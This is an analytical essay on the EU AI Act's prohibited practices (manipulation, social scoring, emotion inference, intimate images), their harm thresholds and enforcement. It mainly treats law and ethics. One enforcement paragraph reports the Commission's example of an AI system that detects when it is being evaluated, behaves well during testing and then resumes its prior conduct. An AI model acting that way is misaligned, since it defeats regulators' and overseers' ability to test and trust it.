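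Other parts of the bioethical debate depend on what is special about embryos. Nobody doubts that borrowers and workers have dignity, so AI lawmakers can avoid the dispute that divided the UN. But they also lose one of the best arguments for banning a practice regardless of consent, because most people who use an AI system can agree to what it does to them, unlike a cloned child or an edited embryo's descendants. The non-identity problem does not arise for these users, because they exist before the system affects them, and researchers can compare how they fare with and without it.

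Changes to the body can be permanent. A kidney seller cannot get her kidney back, and an edited gene may pass to every later generation. A company can usually withdraw or change its software, which weakens the case for an absolute ban in advance, although it cannot recall leaked personal data. The ban on selling body parts also does not easily extend to personal data, because someone who sells her shopping history still has it and can sell it again.

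The convention's rule on predictive tests carries over best to AI because it does not depend on the status of embryos or on treating the body as sacred. An employer who learns that an applicant will probably develop Huntington's disease can reject her for a condition she did not cause and cannot change. Software that predicted the illness from her voice would give the employer the same power without a blood sample. A rule that relied on her consent would protect her poorly in either case if she needed the job.

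## Which practices the EU bans cover

Only two of the ten bans in Article 5 of the AI Act require harm. A third, the ban on social scoring, requires that someone be treated worse. The first eight rows of the table below follow the overview in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, and the last two follow the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council.

| Practice | Does the ban require harm? | What else decides the case |
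|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique distorts someone's behaviour |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Yes, the same threshold | The vulnerability comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | No, but the score must lead to worse treatment | The data come from an unrelated context, or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate |
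| Predicting crime | No | The prediction relies only on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces | No | The scraping is untargeted and feeds a facial recognition database |
| Inferring emotions | No | It happens at work or in education, without a medical or safety reason |
| Sorting people by biometric data | No | The system infers race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
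| Live facial recognition by police | No | It happens in a public place, outside a short list of exceptions |
| Generating intimate images | No | The image is realistic, and the identifiable person in it has not explicitly consented |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | No | National law provides no defence, such as a police investigation |

### Bans that need no harm

Suppose a call centre uses software to infer from workers' voices whether they are bored, and the manager looks at the results once but does nothing about them. No worker has lost anything, but the call centre has broken the EU ban on inferring emotions at work. The workers' agreement would not make this legal, because the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The Oviedo Convention's rule on predictive genetic tests works in much the same way.

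Outside workplaces and education, companies have more freedom to infer people's emotions. The Commission sees no significant harm in a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, as long as it avoids recommending too many depressing ones. Lawmakers may have treated workplaces and education differently because a listener can change music services more easily than a worker can change jobs.

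The ban on predicting crime reflects the view that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. It applies if police software rates a man as a likely burglar because of his age, debts and address, even if such ratings are usually right. It does not apply if a witness saw him at the scene and the software only helps an officer assess his involvement, although the system then counts as high-risk. The Commission also warns that predictions from past crimes can reinforce biases and overlook a person's circumstances. Better software might correct some of these errors, but the man's rating would still be based on what other people did.

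A ban without a harm condition may still be meant to prevent harm, as speed limits are. Lawmakers could forbid untargeted scraping of facial images simply because the resulting databases make stalking easier. They can also weigh harms when they write the exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition if they need it to search for particular victims, prevent threats such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects of certain offences.

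### The conditions of the manipulation ban

The ban on manipulation is much harder to break, because it has four conditions and a regulator must establish all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
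4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because of the first condition, a company can break the ban by selling a system that nobody has used yet.

The second condition covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. A subliminal technique might flash an image too briefly for viewers to notice, or hide a spoken message under other sounds. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include background audio that makes users anxious and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone is deceptive. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

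The ban on manipulation applies even if nobody intended it. The Act therefore avoids the philosophical dispute about whether software can manipulate people without a human manipulator. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they help it score well during training. But the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It also does not usually count a chatbot's factual mistakes as deception if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

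The third condition requires the technique to change the decision, so it excludes some cases that Susser and colleagues would call manipulation. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, a test the Commission borrows from consumer law. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider its effect on a particular individual.

The harm threshold fits poorly with the Commission's appeal to dignity, but it has some basis in the ban's rationale, because the Commission says the ban protects well-being as well as autonomy. This ban does not protect people whose autonomy suffers without harm to their well-being.

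### What makes harm significant

The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and counts damage to property as physical. The Act does not define "significant", so the Commission suggests several considerations:

- how severe the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine
- the context and the cumulative effect of several actions
- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects
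- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant harm, while lasting or irreversible harm typically does. The same injury may be significant for a child but not for an adult.

This guidance partly settles how officials should treat small losses to many people. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but adds that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". A chatbot that costs a million people €3 each would probably fall outside the ban, while one that costs 100 people €30,000 each could fall under it. A chatbot that costs each user €3 every week might also be covered, because the losses would add up to €1,560 per user after ten years. It is less clear whether an authority could add up the losses that 30 separate companies cause to the same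 person.

Psychological harm is harder to assess because it can build up over time without anyone noticing. The Commission discusses two companion apps that imitate human emotions. One makes users so dependent that it may contribute to suicidal behaviour, which could bring it under the ban. The other is also designed to be engaging but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment, so the ban does not cover it. The two apps might sound equally friendly, so their developers could not tell whether the ban applied without studying how the apps affect users.

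### Exploiting vulnerable people

The ban on exploiting vulnerable people has the same harm threshold, but regulators do not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. They also do not have to show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the people this ban protects are already less able to make such decisions.

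One of its examples is a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an algorithm that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with predatory financial products. A harm theorist can support extra protection for both groups because they are easier to hurt. A supporter of dignity would add that the company treats their weakness as an opportunity.

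The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. An app that tricks lonely pensioners out of their savings might still fall under this ban if it exploits difficulties that come with their age. If it targeted lonely 40-year-olds, a regulator would probably have to use the manipulation ban instead and identify a prohibited technique.

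The Commission recommends precaution when it is unclear how much harm a practice will cause vulnerable people. This makes the ban easier to apply before anyone is hurt, but it also means the ban depends less strictly on measurable harm.

### Persuasion that remains lawful

The manipulation ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, a persuader is open about it, gives accurate information and leaves the other person able to judge it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

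The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, for example when a shop uses AI to recognise customers' emotions. It calls this persuasion if customers know about the system and it helps staff support them, but manipulation if the shop hides the system and uses it to offer more expensive products when a customer is most likely to buy. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

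The Commission also suggests that persuasion benefits both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person. This is a poor test on its own, because an honest car dealer may sell someone a car that turns out to be a bad buy, and Lena's lie about her fear of doctors benefited Omar rather than her.

Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable. For example, the Commission says that a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster is not manipulative if it discloses its methods and users freely agree to them. Lawmakers also allow subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if doctors follow the law and medical standards, which include getting explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. In both cases, consent plays the same role as it does under dignity as empowerment.

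Honest persuasion can also cause serious harm. Suppose a chatbot openly recommends a risky investment, explains the risk accurately and convinces a man to invest his savings, which he then loses. The manipulation ban does not apply, no matter how much he loses. It also does not apply to the shop that secretly steers a customer to another tea. Someone who cared only about harm would want to consider the investment case, and someone who cared only about dignity would object to the tea case, but the ban covers only practices to which both justifications apply.

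### A chatbot that helps people stop smoking

The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. Users may feel some discomfort and stress while they quit, but the Commission considers this temporary, unavoidable and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". The ban does not cover the chatbot because, according to the Commission, it is not likely to cause significant harm and involves no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits.

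If the bans are justified by preventing harm, this result is clearly right, because by Feinberg's test a user who would otherwise have kept smoking is better off, even after a few miserable weeks.

The Commission's reasoning is weaker if the chatbot helps most users but seriously hurts a few. Suppose 800 of 10,000 users quit smoking who otherwise wouldn't have, but the subliminal messages push five others into severe depression. The FTC would weigh the benefits against the injuries. Article 5 has no such step, because its test is only whether the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission's remark about long-term benefits makes sense when a user's discomfort leads to better health for that same user, but it doesn't establish that benefits to 800 people could excuse serious harm to five others.

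Whether dignity justifies a ban depends on what the users know. The word "therapeutic" suggests that they came to the chatbot for help, and some may have agreed to subliminal treatment. If they did, the treatment does not violate dignity as empowerment. Dignity as constraint might still rule out a method that bypasses judgement, as German law does with hypnosis in interrogations. But helping a smoker do what he wants is very different from using him as a mere tool.

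Suppose a user downloaded the chatbot for advice on sleep and has no wish to give up cigarettes, but stops smoking without knowing why. Someone who justifies the bans by dignity would object that the company imposed its own aim on him, even if he lived ten years longer as a result. The Commission's reason for excluding the chatbot would still apply, because he has suffered no significant harm. The Commission's chatbot example, unlike its language-learning example, does not mention consent.

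The autonomy argument leads to a less certain answer. If people may lose some autonomy to gain more, the company can point out that nicotine addiction also interferes with people's choices. This defence is convincing for a smoker who has tried to quit many times, but weak for one who enjoys smoking and accepts the risk, because the company has replaced his considered choice with its own. The manipulation ban gives the second smoker no grounds for complaint, though he might have some under other laws, such as data protection law.

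The Commission discusses another wellbeing chatbot that the ban covers. It is also meant to keep people healthy, but it exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, which puts them at risk of a heart attack. A provider that failed to take precautions is responsible even if it did not intend this. The difference between the two chatbots is their effect on health, and the one the Commission permits may well use the more secretive method.

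### The ban on social scoring

The ban on social scoring protects dignity, among other rights, and comes closer to covering harmless wrongs. It applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics. The characteristics may be known, inferred or predicted. A single rating in one specific context is normally not enough. The score must then lead to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" in at least one of two ways:

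- The treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- The treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

Detrimental treatment involves some harm, whereas unfavourable treatment means only that a person fares worse than others. The Commission states that unfavourable treatment does not require any particular harm or damage. For example, a welfare agency might select a woman for an extra fraud check because of her score. If the inspector finds nothing, she has lost little or nothing, but the treatment was still unfavourable. Rewarding some people can also be unfavourable treatment of others, because those who do not receive the reward fare worse.

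The ban applies only if the score has some connection to how people are treated. The tenant whose secret rating changed nothing has no complaint under this ban merely because software rated her. But the system only has to be capable of leading to worse treatment. If its ratings could make landlords reject other applicants because of unrelated data, a regulator could act before anyone was rejected.

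The Commission's examples of banned practices include a city scoring its residents' trustworthiness. The city marks people down for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or doing too little volunteering. It withdraws benefits from low scorers or places them under closer surveillance. The data come from many parts of residents' lives, and the penalties are far too severe for such minor misbehaviour.

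An insurer that records how its customers drive can fall outside the ban. It may charge a driver more for speeding, which makes an accident more likely, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. The size of the loss does not decide which practice is lawful, since this driver loses a measurable sum while the woman who went through a fraud check may have lost nothing.

### Weighing within the scoring ban

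Authorities decide whether treatment is disproportionate by comparing how severely it affects a person's rights with how serious the behaviour was, taking into account the treatment's aim. This comparison resembles the last stage of the German proportionality test. If the insurer tripled a customer's premium for driving slightly too fast once, the increase might be disproportionate, but a smaller increase after months of dangerous driving probably would not be. So although lawmakers banned social scoring in the name of dignity, officials still have to weigh interests case by case.

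The rule on unrelated contexts looks stricter. Its wording makes a score unlawful if it causes worse treatment in an unrelated context, even if the treatment is proportionate. But officials have to decide which contexts are related. The Commission considers it lawful for police to combine data from several contexts if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is justified and proportionate. It also accepts that authorities may use a refugee's behaviour in a camp when they decide on resettlement, subject to migration law, though many people would see less connection between those two than between driving and car insurance.

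It is unclear whether a statistical link makes two contexts related. Suppose a bank found that people who return library books late are more likely to miss loan payments. A harm theorist would want to know how many bad loans the bank could avoid by using library records. A dignity theorist would object that returning a novel late should not affect whether a person can buy a home, however accurate the prediction. The Commission leans towards the second view when it says data should have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score. It also says credit scores are lawful if they use relevant financial information, such as income and expenses, and comply with consumer law.

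Neither part of the ban on social scoring requires that people get a chance to respond to their score. On Waldron's account of dignity, that chance would matter a great deal. A company could comply with the ban by using only relevant data and treating people proportionately, without ever listening to them, although other laws might require a hearing.

### Criticism of the 2021 draft

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, was narrower. In one briefing, an official illustrated the manipulation ban with an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for longer than is safe. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that such examples bordered on the fantastical and predicted that the bans on manipulation would have little practical effect.

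Their main objection was to the harm requirement. They argued that what matters in manipulation is that the manipulator covertly exploits someone's weaknesses for the manipulator's own ends, whether or not the victim suffers physical or psychological harm. They also pointed out that harm can accumulate without any single event being serious, and that domestic abuse law increasingly covers patterns of control instead of separate assaults. The draft also required an intention to distort behaviour, which companies could deny having.

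As an alternative to a harm test, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested a standard like the one in Canadian privacy law, which allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Such a standard would cover more harmless wrongs, but companies would find it harder to predict what was lawful, a serious drawback when the fine can reach 7% of turnover.

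They also criticised the draft ban on social scoring for covering only scores used by public authorities or on their behalf, even though exclusion from a private delivery or transport service can be just as damaging as exclusion from a public one. They expected sellers and users of a scoring system to blame each other for bad outcomes.

Lawmakers later changed much of this. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes several of the changes to the European Parliament.

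| | 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in the manipulation ban | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Is intent to distort behaviour necessary? | Yes | No, the effect is enough |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, which can also be financial |
| Who must suffer it? | An individual | An individual or a group |
| Vulnerabilities | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
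| Who may not use social scores? | Public authorities | Public bodies and private companies |

These changes answer the criticisms about intent and private scoring. The recitals also recognise that harm can accumulate. But the law in force still requires harm, and in one respect the requirement is stricter than in the draft, which did not say that the harm had to be significant. The main objection from 2021 therefore still applies.

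### The 2026 ban on intimate images

Five years after the draft, lawmakers added a ban with no harm requirement. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has covered AI systems that, without an identifiable person's consent, generate or alter realistic images, videos or audio of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the amendment came while regulators in the EU, Britain and Ireland were investigating AI-generated sexualised images, including some from X's chatbot Grok.

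The person's consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular image. If an actress agrees that a film studio may generate one nude scene, the studio must ask her again before using the same software to put her in a second. The amendment treats consent much as the idea of dignity as empowerment does, since the same image can be lawful or unlawful depending on the person's decision.

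The ban applies even if the person depicted never learns about the image and does not suffer because of it. If someone uses a "nudification" app to make a picture of a colleague and deletes it a minute later, the colleague may never know. The app's provider has still broken the ban if the app is intended for such pictures. It is less certain that the user has broken it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission does not extend that exemption to criminal activity, so the answer may depend on national criminal law.

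Lawmakers limited the ban to protect free expression. It does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It also permits brightening an existing intimate image or changing its background, because neither makes the image more explicit. A crude cartoon of a politician might humiliate her more than a realistic picture that nobody sees, but only the realistic picture falls under the ban. The European Parliament and Council describe the restriction on expression as proportionate, so they weighed competing rights when they wrote the rule. Officials who apply it do not have to weigh the victim's harm against the app's benefits.

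The separate ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent. Police may still generate such material in an investigation, and testers may check whether a system's safeguards work, if national law allows it. The ban can apply even when the material is wholly synthetic and depicts no real child, so there may be no particular victim whose rights the image violates. Lawmakers argue that systems that generate this material endanger human dignity and risk normalising sexual violence against children. The claim about normalisation is a prediction about harm, which research could support or weaken. The claim about dignity relies on dignity as constraint, because it protects something beyond the rights of any one person in the picture.

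The high maximum fine may matter less to small companies that make these apps. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the 2025 guidelines cover neither of the new bans. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Much will depend on how the Commission interprets the safeguards that providers of general image generators must install. Lawmakers mention filtering training data, teaching models to refuse requests and checking outputs, but require only measures that are reasonable for the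 particular system.

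## What regulators must prove, and the enforcement record

An inspector who suspects a call centre of inferring its workers' emotions needs little more than access to the software. She has to show that the system infers emotions from voices, that it is used on people at work, and that no medical or safety reason applies. If she suspects the same company of manipulating its customers, she has to prove how the software changed their decisions and what harm followed or was likely to follow.

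### From technique to harm

The European Commission requires a plausible causal link between each stage of manipulation and the next. Suppose an investment app sends customers alarming messages about inflation late at night, when its AI predicts that they are tired, and steers them into a fund with high fees. The regulator must first show that the messages are a manipulative technique. It must then show that they impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision, leading them to buy a fund they would not otherwise have bought. Finally, it must link the purchase to a significant loss.

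The first step depends mostly on documents, such as the messages and the rules for choosing when to send them. The second is harder, because nobody can observe what a customer would have done without the messages. The company's own experiments may help. Suppose it sent the messages to 10,000 customers, of whom 6% bought the fund, and withheld them from another 10,000, of whom 4% bought it. The messages then produced about 200 extra purchases. If they put nobody off buying, about 400 of the 600 buyers would have bought the fund anyway, so the chance that the messages made the difference for any particular buyer is about one in three.

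The company could also argue that the average customer resisted, since the messages changed nothing for 98% of recipients. But officials who apply the Commission's average-person test judge how a typical person would react, and they do not have to prove that a practice affected a certain percentage of people. The experiment would be useful evidence, but it would not settle the case for either side.

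Regulators do not have to wait for the effects to appear. According to the Commission, they may rely on existing scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life, as long as this evidence sufficiently indicates that the technique is likely to distort behaviour. A customer who sued for her own loss would be in a weaker position, because few courts would award damages on a one-in-three chance that the app caused the loss.

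The regulator may also fail to prove the last link, between the distorted decision and the harm. If customers lost money because the fund charged 2% a year more than the one they would otherwise have chosen, the loss follows directly from that decision. If the fund instead fell by a fifth in a market crash, the company would blame the crash. The regulator could answer that a crash is a foreseeable risk of steering cautious savers into shares, but it would have to prove that these savers would otherwise have stayed out of the market.

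### Foreseeable harm and precautions

Authorities should also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. The Commission wants them to judge this objectively, by accepted technical and scientific criteria, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it never thought of the harm. Harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count. For example, a user might become depressed because of events in his personal life that the company knew nothing about.

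The Commission recommends precautions such as explaining what the system can and cannot do, giving users control over it, obeying other relevant laws and following industry standards. The manipulation ban itself does not mention precautions. By adding them, the Commission has brought the ban closer to negligence, where a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care.

This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent harm, because it gives companies a reason to make their systems safer. It fits less well with the appeal to dignity, because a company can take precautions against loss without respecting its customers' judgement.

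Requiring proof of foreseeability also gives companies a reason not to study their products' effects, since a regulator could later use a report predicting the harm against them. The objective standard reduces this incentive, but if no study exists, a regulator still has to work out what a careful company would have discovered.

Testing the system may not help either. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, behaves well during the evaluation and then resumes its earlier conduct. An inspector who tested such a system might find nothing wrong. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not specify whether opacity should count against the company or make the regulator's case harder.

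### Narrow bans and broad protection

In its guidelines, the Commission tells authorities to read the scope of all the bans narrowly, including those that don't require harm. For significant harm, however, it cites the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" and tells authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones. An authority could follow both instructions by being strict about which techniques count as manipulative and generous about which harms to consider. But it could also rely on the first instruction to drop a difficult case or on the second to pursue it.

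National authorities may already differ on whether small losses to many people count as serious harm. Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains in *Forbudt brug af AI*, a set of one-page summaries, that the harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people. A chatbot that costs a million people €3 each might cause enough harm under that wording, but probably not under the Commission's reading, which requires a significant effect on each individual. The Danish sentence may just be loosely drafted, but until a court decides, a company cannot be sure which reading will prevail.

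### Bans with less to prove

For the ban on inferring emotions, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen tells employers to check whether a system infers feelings from biometric data such as voices or facial expressions. An inspector can usually find this out from the supplier's manual, the settings and a few results. Disputes are likely to be about definitions. The agency does not count physical states such as tiredness and pain as emotions, so a call centre might claim that its software detects tiredness rather than boredom.

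The agency justifies the ban on the grounds that AI cannot reliably infer people's feelings and that using it to do so can lead to surveillance and discrimination. The first reason would lose its force if the software improved, but the ban would still apply because regulators don't have to prove that a system is unreliable to establish a violation.

Social scoring falls between the two. A regulator has to connect a score to worse treatment, but can often do this from records. If a housing association puts every applicant with a score under 40 at the bottom of its waiting list, the connection is clear. The regulator does not have to show that a low score changed an applicant's behaviour.

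The Commission also expects providers and deployers to show that their scoring is justified. The housing association would have to explain why it used the data it did and why the treatment was proportionate. This is sensible, since the association knows its reasons and an outsider would have to guess. It does not necessarily shift the burden of proof in court, because the guidelines are not binding and judges reviewing a heavy fine could still require the authority to prove every condition of the ban.

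### Distorted decisions in consumer law

EU consumer law has regulated manipulative selling since 2005 without requiring significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice may be unlawful if it is likely to cause the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission notes that authorities do not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour.

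The decision can be as minor as choosing to enter a shop, as the Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about a supermarket's advertisement for a laptop. The Commission cites the same case for the point that accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a way that distorts decisions. It also cites a 2024 ruling that the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably observant and well informed, may still have cognitive biases.

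The directive's blacklist bans some practices outright, including fake consumer reviews and false claims that an offer is about to expire. A regulator who finds one of these practices does not have to consider the average consumer or estimate the effect on sales.

*Ulovligt på flere niveauer* (Juul, 2026) reports that legitimate Danish companies have begun to advertise with AI-generated people and invented customer stories. The fact-checking organisation TjekDet showed three cases to the Danish Consumer Council, an advocacy group, which considered all of them misleading marketing. The Council's opinion is not a ruling, but an authority that agreed could act more easily under consumer law, because it would not have to show the significant harm that the AI Act's manipulation ban requires.

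Consumer law might protect even the customer whom a shopping assistant secretly steers to another tea at the same price, because she made a purchase she would not otherwise have made. An authority would not have to show that she lost money, but it would still have to show that the method was misleading or aggressive, or that it breached the standard of care expected of an honest trader.

The directive's stated aim is to protect consumers' economic interests, so consumer law is not dignity-based even though authorities don't have to prove financial loss. Lawmakers assumed that distorted decisions tend to cost people money and banned the practices that distort them, much as they ban speeding whether or not it causes harm. Someone who accepts only harm-based bans can therefore support a rule that doesn't require proof of harm, provided that the practice it forbids is harmful often enough.

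Consumer law also covers only traders dealing with consumers, so it would not apply to a political campaign that used AI to manipulate voters. Its maximum fines are usually lower too. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law must allow fines of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned, whereas the AI Act allows up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Lawmakers can more easily defend a low standard of proof when the penalty is smaller.

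### Compensation for distress

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an authority can fine a company for misusing personal data even if nobody suffers, but a person seeking compensation under Article 82 must prove damage, which can be distress or financial loss.

In May 2023 the Court of Justice decided a case close to the philosophers' examples of harmless wrongs. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. One man learned that it had linked him to a party he did not support. The company had not passed this on to anyone, but he was upset and claimed €1,000. The court held that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not reject a claim merely because the distress was not serious enough.

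A claimant seeking compensation must show actual damage, however small. Under the manipulation ban, an authority can act before anyone is harmed, but only if the likely harm is significant.

Even without a minimum, distress can be difficult to prove. Lov&Data's *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (2026) describes four related claims that Denmark's Supreme Court decided on 19 December 2025, in its first judgment on such compensation. In 2018 someone stole a laptop from Gladsaxe town hall. It held a spreadsheet with the names, addresses and national identity numbers of about 20,000 people, and coded information about their social benefits. Four of those people told the court that they had suffered poor sleep, anxiety and flashbacks.

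All four claimants lost. The judges accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, but only if it is well founded. They found no sign that anyone had misused the data in the years since the theft. According to Lov&Data, the claimants also had no evidence of their distress beyond their own accounts.

The result is harsh on people who cannot know where their data went, because a thief who quietly sold the spreadsheet would leave no more evidence than one who wiped the laptop. But if a court accepted every claimant's word, a municipality could owe money to 20,000 people over one stolen computer, including any who had not worried about the theft.

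Claimants do better when they can show a consequence. In August 2025 a Danish appeal court awarded 2,500 kroner (about €335) to a person after Hillerød municipality mistakenly shared their health information with someone who then used it in a family law case. Lov&Data reported early in 2026 that the Supreme Court was due to review the award.

| Rule | Who brings the case | Effect on decisions | Harm |
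|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation | Public authority | The technique must distort a decision or aim to | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| AI Act: emotions at work | Public authority | None | None |
| AI Act: social scoring | Public authority | None | None, but the score must lead to worse treatment |
| Consumer law | Usually a public authority, competitor or consumer group | Likely to change the average consumer's decision | None |
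| Data protection: compensation | The person affected | None | Actual damage of any size |

### SCHUFA and automated credit scores

Courts ruled against scoring practices before the AI Act's ban applied. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to lenders. A person who was refused a loan asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weighting of the data as a trade secret.

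The legal question was whether SCHUFA had made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts only fully automated decisions, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation of the score, because the bank had not calculated it and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

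The judgment allows credit scoring under Article 22's exceptions for consent, contracts and laws with suitable safeguards. But the judges treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company must show that an exception covers its practice. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the same court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result.

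These rulings answer part of the objection based on Waldron's account of dignity. An applicant who knows why she got a low score can dispute it, and the ban on social scoring does not guarantee her that ability. The rulings also reduce the risk that the seller and the user of a score would blame each other, a risk Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius identified in the draft AI Act.

### SyRI and secret risk reports

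The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records from public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Officials could investigate anyone the system flagged, and they did not have to tell people that it had processed their data.

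Civil society groups and a trade union challenged the law, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used.

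The challengers did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person. The judges considered a risk report in itself a significant interference with someone's private life. The ban on social scoring does not require proof of loss either.

Secrecy hurt the government's case here, because a state that interferes with a right must justify doing so. In a manipulation case, secrecy is more likely to help the company, since the regulator has to reconstruct what the system did. Neither SyRI nor SCHUFA is a precedent on Article 5 or rests on human dignity as a separate legal ground.

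### Who enforces Article 5

Each member state had to appoint one or more market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025 to enforce the bans. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them against the EU's own institutions. The authorities can start a case themselves or respond to a complaint. The Commission notes that people affected by a system may complain, as may anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach. Complainants do not have to show that they suffered damage.

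If a case crosses borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts elsewhere. The Commission can then decide whether the system is a prohibited practice, so that the same product is not lawful in Austria but banned in Italy.

Fines are less uniform because each country decides whether, and to what extent, authorities can fine public bodies. This matters for social scoring and predictive policing, where the offender may well be a city or a police force. A country could ban its police from predicting crime by personality yet exempt them from fines. According to the Commission, EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

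Denmark divides enforcement of the bans between three bodies. According to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, published by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, that agency enforces the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and inferring emotions. The data protection authority enforces the bans on crime prediction and biometric sorting. The legal text in Retsinformation, Denmark's official law database, makes the courts' administration responsible for AI that courts use outside their judicial work.

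The digitalisation minister, Olsen, introduced the bill that created this system in February 2025 (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). It let the authorities demand information, inspect premises, publish selected decisions and impose temporary bans. A temporary ban may matter more than a fine when an app is spreading quickly, because it can stop the practice while officials are still gathering evidence about harm.

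### The record to December 2026

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a finding of breach under Article 5 by early December 2026, 16 months after enforcement became possible. Small or unpublished cases may exist, since 27 countries keep their own records and not every authority publishes its decisions.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the Danish agency had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries. Telemarketing is a sensible place to start because software that analyses calls could infer employees' moods, which is banned, or help employees press customers into buying, which is banned only if the other conditions of manipulation or exploitation are met. The announcement shows that an authority is checking for banned practices, but an inspection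 can end without finding a breach.

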